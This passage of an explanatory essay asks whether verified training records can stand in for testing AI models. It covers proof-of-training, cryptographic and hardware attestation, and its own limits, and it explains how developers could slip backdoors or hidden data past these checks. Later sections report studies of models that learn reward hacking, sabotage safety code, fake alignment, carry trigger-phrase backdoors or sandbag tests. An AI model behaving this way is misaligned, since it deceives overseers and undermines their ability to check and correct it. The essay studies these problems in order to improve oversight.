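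The memory test relies on a side effect of training: a model does slightly better on text it has just seen than on similar text it has never seen. Choi and colleagues measure this using the loss, a score for how badly the model predicts a text:

memorisation = average loss on unseen examples − loss on this example

The experiments used GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million weights, and models with up to a billion. On average, memory of a segment of training data was strongest at the checkpoint right after that segment, then gradually faded. Testing 1% of the data was enough to see the pattern. The seed and memory checks together used about 1.3% as much compute as the original run.

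Re-running segments costs extra. The GPT-2 run had 18 segments, so repeating just one would add more than 5%. The verifier starts from a saved checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next one, and calculates:

reproduction error = distance between the repeated and claimed checkpoints ÷ average distance the two have moved from the starting checkpoint

Chip noise produces a small error. A large one suggests that the segment involved something other than the claimed training.

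These checks caught several kinds of fraud. A developer might join the start of one training run to the end of another, to hide what the model learned early in the second. The weights jump at the join, and the model after it hasn't memorized data from the segments before it. The developer can smooth out the jump by inventing checkpoints, but these won't have memorized the data they were supposedly trained on. The memory test also detected when a developer had skipped as little as 5% of the claimed data.

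Undeclared extra data is harder to catch. The memory test doesn't work here because the verifier doesn't know which texts to test. Re-running a segment of training exposed the extra data, even when it was computer code making up only 5% of otherwise ordinary web text, but the verifier has to pick the right segment. A large addition makes the weights move unusually far, which shows where to look. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest amount of extra data in a few segments would go undetected, as would small direct edits to the weights. A developer could use either to insert a backdoor.

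The protocol also fails for reinforcement learning, where the model produces much of the data during training, so nobody can hash it in advance. This is a serious gap, because the faulty rewards at Anthropic and the graders that could read models' reasoning were both problems with reinforcement learning.

### Catching smaller changes

Later methods are better at detecting small changes. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) covers the case of a customer who pays a provider to fine-tune a model according to a published recipe. Auditors re-run segments of the training and compare gradients, the adjustments that training would make next, rather than weights, because a harmful change can be too small to distinguish from the normal variation in weights. Su, Yao and colleagues measured how much gradients from honest runs differ across ten types of chip, and they treat anything well outside that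 range as cheating.

Su and colleagues tested this against a provider that nudged the model towards wrong answers on chosen examples. With no check, the attack changed 86% of the targeted answers from Qwen3-4B, a language model with about 4 billion weights. Their adaptation of the 2023 memory test did not weaken the attack. Comparing weights stopped it when the auditors had a checkpoint for every step, but every attack succeeded when checkpoints were 2,000 steps apart. Comparing gradients stopped every attack at both checkpoint spacings.

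In an image classifier, the attack succeeded on all ten chosen targets, while overall accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%. A check on the training process caught the attack, which a supervisor looking only at benchmark scores would almost certainly have missed.

However, auditors can catch cheating only in the segments they re-run, so by the same arithmetic as the 3/n rule, they can easily catch it only if it is widespread. When auditors re-run a random 5% of the segments, a provider who cheats in 59 has a 95% chance of getting caught, but one who cheats in a single segment has only a 5% chance. Su and colleagues try to make up for this by requiring a deposit, which the provider loses if it fails an audit. By their formula, if the audit has a 5% chance of catching a cheating provider and a 0.5% chance of wrongly rejecting an honest one, the deposit and the provider's fee for the job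 must add up to roughly 21 times what the provider would gain by cheating. This may be workable for a cloud company that fine-tunes small models, but a frontier company seems unlikely to put down 21 times the value of a secret advantage over its rivals.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that records every training step. Each entry contains fingerprints of the data and of the weights before and after the step. The weights at the start of a step must match those at the end of the previous one, so the developer cannot swap the model between steps. The system then repeats a random 1% of the steps. For a model with 2 billion weights, this made training at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory.

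Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of inserted, removed or swapped data, in amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. But they spread the altered data evenly over the run. Repeating 1% of the steps gives a 95% chance of catching a developer who alters about 300 steps, but only a 1% chance of catching one who fits every change into a single step. The method's security depends on how much lasting harm a developer can do in a few steps, and on a disguised program that signs the records on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot copy or alter how this program works, which is a strong assumption to make about a frontier AI company.

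### Checking a run without seeing its secrets

Choi and colleagues' verifier has to see the data, code and weights, which are some of a company's most valuable secrets. To protect them, companies could allow re-runs only in a sealed, offline facility. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* makes this its tentative first choice. Lawfare reports that the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have also demonstrated how the parties to a check can inspect each other's code without having to trust a human inspector to keep secrets.

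Cryptography offers another way to prove that a training record is true. A company first publishes a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) explains that a commitment reveals nothing about its contents and that the company cannot change them later. The company can then use a zero-knowledge proof to show an outsider that a statement about the contents is true without revealing anything else. For example, it could prove that it trained a model correctly on a committed dataset while keeping both the model and the dataset secret.

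These proofs still take an extremely large amount of computation. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) cites a system that takes about 250 seconds to prove one fine-tuning step on a model with 13 billion weights, even though the step adjusts only a small add-on to the model. A full training run has a very large number of much bigger steps. An earlier estimate put the overhead of proving frontier training at about 500,000 times the computation needed for the training itself. Existing systems also convert the model's arithmetic into a form that suits the proof, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed.

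Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think they can reduce the overhead on the training run to between 2% and 10% by proving only random samples of it. The company would commit to its data, initial weights and procedure before training, and to intermediate results during it. Devices on the network cables would independently record fingerprints of the traffic between machines. An auditor could then pick any step and demand a proof of it. If 1% of the numbers in a large calculation had been changed, checking 4,605 of them at random would miss the change only about once in 10^20 attempts, but a change to one number in a million would usually go undetected.

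Nobody has built this system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a proof of concept would take about three years, and they list thirteen open problems. The riskiest is proving backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to adjust the weights, at a useful scale. If that is impossible, they will have to rethink the design. The design leaves out reinforcement learning and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text.

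Trusted hardware adds much less overhead. The chip runs the work in an isolated area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the chip also signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer. *PAL*M* (2026) reports an overhead of between 0.014% and 5.61% when using this approach to attest the training of GPT-2. For older chips without such protection, *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes a small trusted core that rechecks random samples of their work.

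The weakness of hardware attestation is that outsiders have to trust the manufacturer and the physical security of the chips. Security researchers have extracted signing keys from fully updated machines and run GPU work outside the protected area while still passing NVIDIA's attestation. An AI company that wanted to cheat would have its own chips in its own buildings and plenty of time to tamper with them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including governments, as an open problem.

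| | Re-running segments | Zero-knowledge proofs | Trusted hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders must trust | The verifier's discretion and choice of samples; for Su and colleagues, an honest majority of auditors; for Liu and Sharma, a tamper-resistant program | The cryptography and the software that checks the proof | The chip maker, the chip's physical security and the software it runs |
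| Cost | 1.3% for the 2023 memory and seed checks, plus re-runs; 14.3% for Su and colleagues with 5% of segments audited; up to 19% more time for Liu and Sharma | About 250 seconds for one small fine-tuning step; 2–10% for an unbuilt design | 0.014–5.61% in *PAL\*M* |
| Largest model shown | 2 billion weights in pretraining; 4 billion in fine-tuning that adjusted only some of them | 13 billion weights, for one step of fine-tuning a small add-on | GPT-2 |
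| What stays secret | Little from the verifier in the 2023 method; Liu and Sharma can hide the training method from the public | Data and weights | Data and weights, if the chip's protection holds |

All these demonstrations are far too small to settle whether the methods would work on current frontier models, which can have around a trillion weights. Ansari places cryptographic proof of training among the least mature of twenty hardware-related mechanisms, and among those that a treaty would need most. These methods also could not yet support the highest of Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels, which is meant for such treaties.

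### A true record of a harmful run

Even if researchers solve all these problems, a flawless proof would establish only the record's integrity, meaning that the recorded inputs and procedure produced the model's weights. It would leave open the record's adequacy, meaning whether those inputs and that procedure were good enough to support a claim about safety. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar limit. A trusted computer can guarantee that a program fetched a weather report from a particular website, but not that the report is correct.

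In a hypothetical case, a company must report any model it trains with more than 10^25 operations. It secretly trains a large model, Teacher, with five times that amount. Because of faulty training environments, Teacher has learned to fake results when it cannot finish a task. The company has Teacher write 200,000 answers to programming and research questions, keeps the ones that look best, and uses them to fine-tune a small public model, Student. For the fine-tuning run, which uses 10^20 operations, the company follows the proper procedure. It commits to the answers in advance, derives the seed from them, and proves every step of the run.

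The verifier correctly confirms that Student started from the public weights, trained on exactly the committed answers, and ended with the weights that the company released. But the hash identifies only the text of the answers, so the proof contains no evidence that Teacher exists. A supervisor who accepted the proof as evidence of safety would know nothing about the model that had taught Student how to behave. Reading the answers might not help, because a model can pass on traits through data that looks harmless.

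*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a working training platform that automatically signs an inventory of the dataset, the base model and the settings. The platform can reliably detect later tampering with any of these, but the inventory covers only the training step.

The supervisor could demand proof of where the answers came from. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes existing systems that can prove that a committed model produced a given output, so the company could prove that Teacher wrote the answers. The supervisor would then want the records of Teacher's training, and of any model that had written data for Teacher. In 2025 Balan and colleagues knew of no AI pipeline that was verifiable from end to end, and found that current pipelines were not fully verifiable at the stage where developers turn raw data into a training set. Even a complete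 chain of proofs would only show that Teacher had trained in those particular environments, and somebody would still have to notice that the environments were faulty.

The invented population from the first section gives a rough idea of how much integrity helps by itself. There, 80 of the 100 dangerous models had clean records, and a model with a clean record had an 8.6% chance of being dangerous. Suppose 20 of those 80 records were forgeries and attestation exposed them all. That would leave 60 dangerous models and 855 safe ones with clean records, and the chance of danger would fall only to about 6.6%. Attestation would help much more if most dangerous models came from companies that lied about their training, and not at all if they all came from companies that honestly followed an inadequate procedure.

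### Claims that a proof can settle

Attestation alone can settle some narrower claims, such as how much compute a declared run used, if the proof covers every step. The compute behind the finished model may be far greater, as it was for Student. Ansari mentions distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, as a possible way around compute thresholds. To rule out hidden runs, supervisors would have to monitor whole data centres. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes a way to do this without exposing confidential work. It assumes that ordinary use of a model has a property that frontier training lacks.

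A proof can also show whether a developer trained on a particular document. Liu and Sharma's records support proofs of both inclusion and exclusion, so a company could show that it had left out a certain paper on pathogens. But the check compares fingerprints of exact text, so it would presumably miss a paraphrase or a translation of the paper. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design would allow a broader claim, that a public classifier had flagged less than a stated share of the data as dangerous. A supervisor would still have to judge whether the classifier can recognise dangerous data.

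Deciding whether training rewarded deception mostly takes judgement. If the methods worked for reinforcement learning, a company could prove that it had used the graders it disclosed. Reviewers would then know they were examining the right graders, but would still have to work out what those graders rewarded.

The claim closest to practical use is that a model achieved a stated score on a test. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), an auditor chooses some texts, and the company proves that its committed weights achieve a stated score on them, without revealing the weights. Although its name includes "proof of training", the method checks the score, not the training steps that led to it. *PAL\*M* uses trusted hardware to attest a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. A company could also prove to its users that it is serving the same committed model, which would address the worry that evaluators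 had tested a different version. But the proof of the score would still be valid if the model had recognised the test and deliberately underperformed, because it covers only the score.

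## Whether knowing the training predicts the capabilities

Even a complete record that outsiders can verify lists only what went into a model. To skip testing, a supervisor would have to work out from those inputs what the model can do and how it will behave. Developers can forecast a model's training loss quite well, but loss is a poor guide to the abilities that worry supervisors. Nobody has an established method for forecasting behaviour.

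### What a scaling law predicts

A language model predicts text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the loss measures how inaccurate its predictions are. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The developer gives the model the first three words and takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigns to "chocolate". A probability of 50% gives 0.69, and 90% gives 0.11. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of these values over many tokens.

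The loss falls in a regular way as models and datasets grow. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used formula, which in simpler letters is:

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large the model became, because text is partly unpredictable. The developer estimates E, a, b and the other constants by training small models. Compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so if the developer splits a compute budget C optimally between model size and data, the loss above E is proportional to C^(−ab/(a+b)). In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a at about 0.34 and b at about 0.28. With those values, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the remaining loss above E.

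A developer can therefore forecast the loss of an expensive model before training it, but only after careful experiments on small models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted the formula to models with 4 to 34 million weights. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, they saw no scaling law. With 64 the law appeared but was imprecise, and with 256 it became accurate. The formula's constants also depend on the data. So a supervisor who knows only a model's size and the amount of data can't calculate its loss without the results of the developer's small experiments.

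### Same loss, different abilities

The loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens have little to do with whether a model can complete a hard task. Suppose a 1,000-token program works only if five particular tokens are correct, and a model gives each of those five a 10% chance. It will get all five right about once in 100,000 attempts. A model that gives each of them a 90% chance will succeed 59% of the time. If the two models do equally well on the other 995 tokens, their losses on the program differ by only 0.011.

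Pretraining loss also leaves out whatever the model learns later. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, and that much of o3's advantage came from reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) identifies two more pairs of OpenAI models with similar losses. The models in each pair differ widely in the capability score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from benchmark results.

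| Models with similar pretraining loss | Earlier model's score | Later model's score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 | 126.2 | 153.3 |
| GPT-4o and o3 | 128.8 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 | 137.6 | 158.7 |

Even the smallest of these gaps, 18 points, equals about three years of progress at the rate Epoch AI found for models that don't reason at length before answering. Reinforcement learning was only one of the causes. According to Epoch AI, developers also began to spend more computation on each answer and to have models write out their reasoning within the same few months.

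Progress was also uneven. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such constrained conditions. If so, a supervisor could use a list of the training environments, but not the pretraining loss, to help guess where a model had improved most.

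Models pretrained on the same data seem to be equally capable when their loss is equal. Lourie, Cho and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that this holds across changes in size, training settings and architecture, and they rely on it in their own work. The finding is useful to a company comparing its own base models, but much less so to a regulator comparing two companies with different secret datasets.

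Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that governments were writing rules on the assumption that larger pretraining runs are the path to more advanced AI. He also saw growing evidence that pretraining was reaching its limits, but later figures from OpenAI contradict this. His warning still seems right, because a rule based on pretraining loss would have registered almost no progress at OpenAI between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

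### The year the trend broke

OpenAI released those figures, the losses of its base models, in November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki argued that companies should use loss to compare models and inform shared safety standards. Under his proposal, as Kaplan describes it, each company would set limits based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a given milestone. Strictly speaking, loss is a test result for an unfinished model, but training inputs predict it better than any other test result.

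In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed the losses of 13 models on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code that the models had not trained on. Until early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. From February it fell at a rate of about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and METR now gives a range of four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

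Extending the old trend into 2026 would have given a badly wrong forecast. The trend plots loss against dates, so the break doesn't show that OpenAI's scaling laws failed, and the company may have forecast each model accurately from its own experiments. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that the break fits what was already public. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If this is right, a supervisor with the company's internal records could probably have predicted the drop, which an outsider could not have done from a chart of past releases.

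Part of the break could also be an artefact. OpenAI admits that the set of test code is small, and the company changed how its models divide text into tokens during the period. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may come from the measurement, though the blog Don't Worry About the Vase expresses doubt about this.

Capabilities kept improving at roughly the same pace when the loss began to fall faster. Epoch AI describes the best scores as rising in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The best score rose from 155.1 for GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, which is close to that rate. So for about three years capability rose at OpenAI while the loss barely changed, and then the loss fell several times faster while capability rose at about the same rate as before. According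 to Techkoll, METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, and using them better can raise benchmark scores with little change in loss.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Supervisors worry that a model's abilities may not improve as smoothly as its loss. Wei, Tay and colleagues argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that many do not. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones lack it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted it. For example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a set of simple arithmetic problems across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 operations.

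Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps come mostly from the scoring. More than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two measures. One of these, exact match, gives no credit to an answer with even one wrong digit. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, performance improved smoothly with model size. Using many more test questions, they also found that the small models did slightly better than chance.

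Steady progress can look like a jump. For example, suppose a task takes 50 steps, the model has the same chance of getting each step right, and one mistake ruins the attempt. The chance of success is then the per-step accuracy raised to the 50th power.

| Accuracy on each step | Chance of completing all 50 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 7.7% |
| 98% | 36% |
| 99% | 60% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

As the model's accuracy on each step rises gradually from 90% to 99%, it goes from almost always failing the full task to usually succeeding. A forecaster who had measured the accuracy of each step on smaller models could in principle have predicted the change.

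The forecast has to be extremely precise. If the forecaster expects 98% accuracy per step and is off by one percentage point, the true chance of completing the task could be 22% or 60%. Testing only the whole task gives even less warning. At 90% per step, 100 attempts have about a 60% chance of producing no success at all, so the tester would probably record the model as unable to do the task. Real models can also notice and fix their own mistakes, which violates the assumption that one error makes the whole task fail. A model that gets better at fixing them could improve much faster than the table shows.

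The forecaster also needs to choose the task in advance and know its steps, which is reasonable for arithmetic but harder for a cyberattack that no one has thought of yet.

Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is a good reason to give partial credit when forecasting, but it doesn't make the jumps harmless. If an attack on a power station fails at step 49, it causes little damage, so the all-or-nothing score still matters to a supervisor. Better scoring also doesn't remove every jump. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites later research in which some abilities still appeared abruptly.

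### How accurate the forecasts are

Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tasks that earlier researchers had used to study scaling. As pretraining loss fell, performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, it was noisy, showed no trend, reversed direction, got worse or rose abruptly. Small changes in the set-up could also change the results. One test of common-sense reasoning scaled cleanly in one research group's experiments and erratically in another's, which used a different number of answer choices. Measuring the loss on different text could reverse which of two training datasets looked better.

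Apple researchers got better results by skipping the loss and predicting test scores directly from compute. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, used the formula

−log(accuracy) = A/C^α

where C is training compute and A and α are constants for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, they first corrected the accuracy for guessing. The 50-step example leads to the same formula if the error rate on each step falls as a power of compute, because the chance of completing n steps with a small error rate e is about exp(−ne).

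Krajewski and colleagues fitted this formula to smaller models and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across twelve benchmarks, the error averaged 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on a science quiz to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems.

An error of two percentage points is small for a benchmark score but would be enormous for the accuracy of each step in a 50-step task. A forecast of 98% accuracy per step would be compatible with a true accuracy of 96%, which gives a 13% chance of finishing the task, or with one near 100%, which makes success almost certain. The largest models studied were also trained with about 4 × 10^22 operations, roughly 250 times less than the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

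Forecasts of a model's capabilities become less reliable as the gap in compute widens between that model and the smaller models used to make the forecast. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) reports that, for the models and benchmark it studied, forecasts of how often a model solves a problem were useful across gaps of up to about a hundredfold and unreliable beyond that. OpenAI did forecast GPT-4's average performance on a set of programming problems from models with a thousandth of its compute, as Krajewski and colleagues note, but performance on individual problems did not always follow the trend.

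Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, found a more accurate method that uses more than the training inputs. They show an unfinished model a solution written by an expert or a stronger model, and measure how well it predicts each token. A model that can't yet solve the problem may still predict the right next step. They used early checkpoints of a model with 7 billion weights to predict its scores on ten benchmarks after 18 times as much training. The typical error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from the loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute. The forecasts from the loss were off by 0.1 points on one science test but by 13.1 on a harder version, and a supervisor wouldn't know beforehand how large an error to expect.

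They also ranked 18 reasoning models from different developers. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.81 with their method and 0.36 with loss on ordinary web text. These results are encouraging for forecasting in general, but less so for replacing tests, because the forecast requires running checkpoints of the model on material from the task itself, which is direct evaluation done earlier. For a dangerous task, someone would also have to write out good solutions.

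All these studies used public benchmarks and mostly small models, and their forecasts covered pretraining much better than reinforcement learning. Outsiders also seldom know how much compute a company used, because few companies publish it, so *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) offers release dates as an alternative input. A supervisor with full training records would do better, but would still be forecasting average scores rather than one dangerous skill.

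### Hacking skills that nobody set out to teach

Anthropic had a surprise of this sort with Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 the company reported that the model could find serious flaws in widely used software and write working attacks that exploit them. Anthropic said that it had not explicitly trained the model to do this, and that the abilities had emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. In one test, models tried to write working attacks using flaws in the Firefox browser that its developers had since fixed. Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

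Writing such an attack takes a long series of correct steps, so the 50-step example may well explain part of the jump. A data inspector who read the training tasks would have found a lot of programming. Repairing a flaw takes much the same understanding as exploiting it, and anyone who knew that would have expected the model to get better at hacking. But probably nobody could have predicted the size of the jump from the records, since even Anthropic, which had them all, at first underestimated the model's risks.

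The company's statement also describes what it intended and doesn't specify how much computer security material the pretraining data and coding tasks contained. Full records could settle that. Without those records, a supervisor who tested hacking skills only in models with obvious hacking training would have skipped Mythos Preview. Choosing which models to test by their overall coding ability would have worked better.

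### Insecure code and broad misalignment

Training can also change a model's dispositions in ways that are even harder to foresee. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw it doesn't mention. The examples contained nothing about politics, ethics or AI. They asked the fine-tuned model open-ended questions on unrelated subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers, but the fine-tuned model gave them about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans.

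A data inspector who checked the code would have found the flaws and expected a model that writes insecure code, but its other behavior surprised even specialists. Before publishing, the team gave AI safety researchers a long list of possible results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising.

A control experiment makes the inspector's job look harder. The team trained another model on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as a computer security class. That model did not become broadly misaligned. An inspector who scanned only the assistant's code would have reached the same conclusion about both datasets.

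### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

The training data in the insecure-code experiment had a visible flaw. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues used data without one. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and filtered out every answer that contained anything except numbers in the right format. They then fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same original model, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training.

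The same thing happened with misalignment. Fine-tuning on insecure code had made the teacher misaligned, and the researchers also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave misaligned answers to about 10% of open questions, while students of ordinary teachers did so less than 1% of the time.

The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different original models, and the mathematics suggests why. Suppose that both start with the same weights and that the teacher acquires its trait through a small change d to those weights. On any given input, its output then changes by about Jd, where J is a matrix that describes how the output responds to each weight. If the student learns to copy that output by reducing the squared error, its own weights move in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

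dᵀJᵀJd = |Jd|²

which is never negative. So copying the teacher on any subject at all, even lists of numbers, tends to pull the student towards the teacher's weights, and the trait comes along with them. A model with different starting weights has a different J, and the argument no longer holds.

No inspector could have predicted the result by reading the numbers. Cloud and colleagues also had language models look for the traits in the data, and the models could not detect them reliably. A record of where the data came from would have been far more useful, because it would have shown that a misaligned model wrote every example and that the student shared that model's starting weights. Those facts are enough to warn anyone who knows about the effect. Before 2025, though, even an inspector with that record might have approved the data, reasonably assuming that digits are harmless.

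### From cheating on tests to sabotage

Both of those experiments used fine-tuning data that researchers had built for the purpose. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025) came closer to ordinary training. The researchers further trained a pretrained model on documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a test program exit early so that it appears to have passed. They then applied reinforcement learning in real coding environments from Anthropic's own training that were vulnerable to these tricks.

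The model learned to cheat, as intended. At about the same point in training, its scores worsened on every test of misalignment, although nobody had trained it to do anything those tests measured. When the researchers asked it to work on code for a project to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. In half of its answers to simple questions about its goals, its reasoning showed it pretending to be aligned. Ordinary safety training with human feedback then made the model behave well in conversations that resembled that training, but it remained misaligned on some agentic tasks.

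An inspector would easily have predicted the cheating, because the record included both the documents and the faulty graders. The sabotage would have been harder to predict. Betley and colleagues had already published their findings, so an informed inspector might have suspected that one bad behavior would spread to others, but would have had no way to calculate how far.

One of the remedies would probably have misled the inspector. The researchers added a line to the training prompts telling the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its misalignment on the other tests fell by 75% to 90%, presumably because it no longer learned to see itself as a model that breaks rules. A reviewer who found thousands of prompts permitting a model to cheat would likely see them as a flaw in the training, even though they made it safer.

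### Screening for known links

Supporters of process evidence can reply that these results are no longer surprising now that researchers have published them. A supervisor can search the record for insecure code with no stated purpose, trace which models wrote the training data, and check whether graders reward cheating. A program can do much of this across the whole record. Anthropic's audit of its computer-use environments was a successful search of this kind.

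Some evidence also suggests that screening can work on data that looks innocent. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues identified directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as malice or flattery. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how much further each training example lay along these directions than the model's own answer. The difference predicted which datasets would push the model towards a trait, and identified some examples that a language model checking the text had missed. The method needs the model as well as the data, so records alone are not enough.

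The reply works for links that researchers have already found. But they found all three by training a model and then testing it, so a supervisor who gave up testing would lose the means of finding more. Screening can also produce many false alarms, because insecure code is common on the internet and companies routinely train new models on the output of older ones. To decide which of these cases matter, a supervisor needs to know whether the older model was misaligned, which usually requires testing it.

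Screening the training data can show testers what to include in their tests, as another of Betley and colleagues' experiments illustrates. They trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. Without the phrase, the model gave misaligned answers to the selected questions less than 0.1% of the time, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would almost certainly have passed it. With the phrase, about half of its answers were misaligned. An inspector could have found the phrase in the training data without knowing its wider effect, and a tester who then added it to the questions would have discovered the misalignment.

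## Whether process review still works when models exceed their examiners

The inspectors in those experiments would have misread the training data because nobody had yet discovered its effects. A more lasting problem arises when models become better than their examiners at the very work the examiners have to judge. That prospect leads to an argument for supervising procedures:

1. An examiner cannot judge work that takes more skill than the examiner has.
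2. Models will surpass their examiners in more and more fields.
3. An examiner without those skills can still understand the procedures a company followed.
4. Supervision of the most capable models therefore has to rest on procedures.

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, make a similar case for "management-based regulation", under which the law requires each firm to identify its own risks, plan how to reduce them and document what it does, while regulators or outside auditors check the plans. They argue that regulators know less than the firms and that outsiders may be practically unable to monitor every output that could do harm. Where harms are hidden or hard to define, they think management-based regulation may often be the only practical option. But their main concern is how varied and changeable AI is, and they would still have firms test their models as part of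 managing them. Hubinger came closer to the premise that models exceed their examiners when he argued that a tester has to outwit a deceptive model. However, he wanted developers to prove that they understood their models, which is much harder than following a procedure.

Even if all three premises are true, they show only that procedures are what examiners can judge. Procedures could still be a poor guide to how dangerous a model is.

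### Work that a non-expert can check

Mathematics is probably the field where models have most clearly surpassed their examiners. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released AI-generated papers on 372 open problems. One proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best answers to hard optimisation problems. The next day, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for many years towards proving the conjecture, found that paper impossible to read without AI help.

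A non-expert can still check the proof, because OpenAI supplied a version for Lean, a proof checker. This version states the theorem and every step in a formal language, and a program called the kernel accepts it only if each step follows from the rules of logic. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, notes that anyone can download an earlier set of OpenAI's proofs and verify them in minutes.

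In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic's models had proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a stronger form of the most famous problem in number theory. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, as Aaronson reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 600 days.

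An examiner still has to read the statement of the theorem, since a flawless proof of the wrong statement is useless. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer found in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that 42% of OpenAI's October results came with a complete Lean certificate, and that four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Checking the match is sometimes fairly easy. One result about the Riemann zeta function has a 199-page proof, but its statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition of the function.

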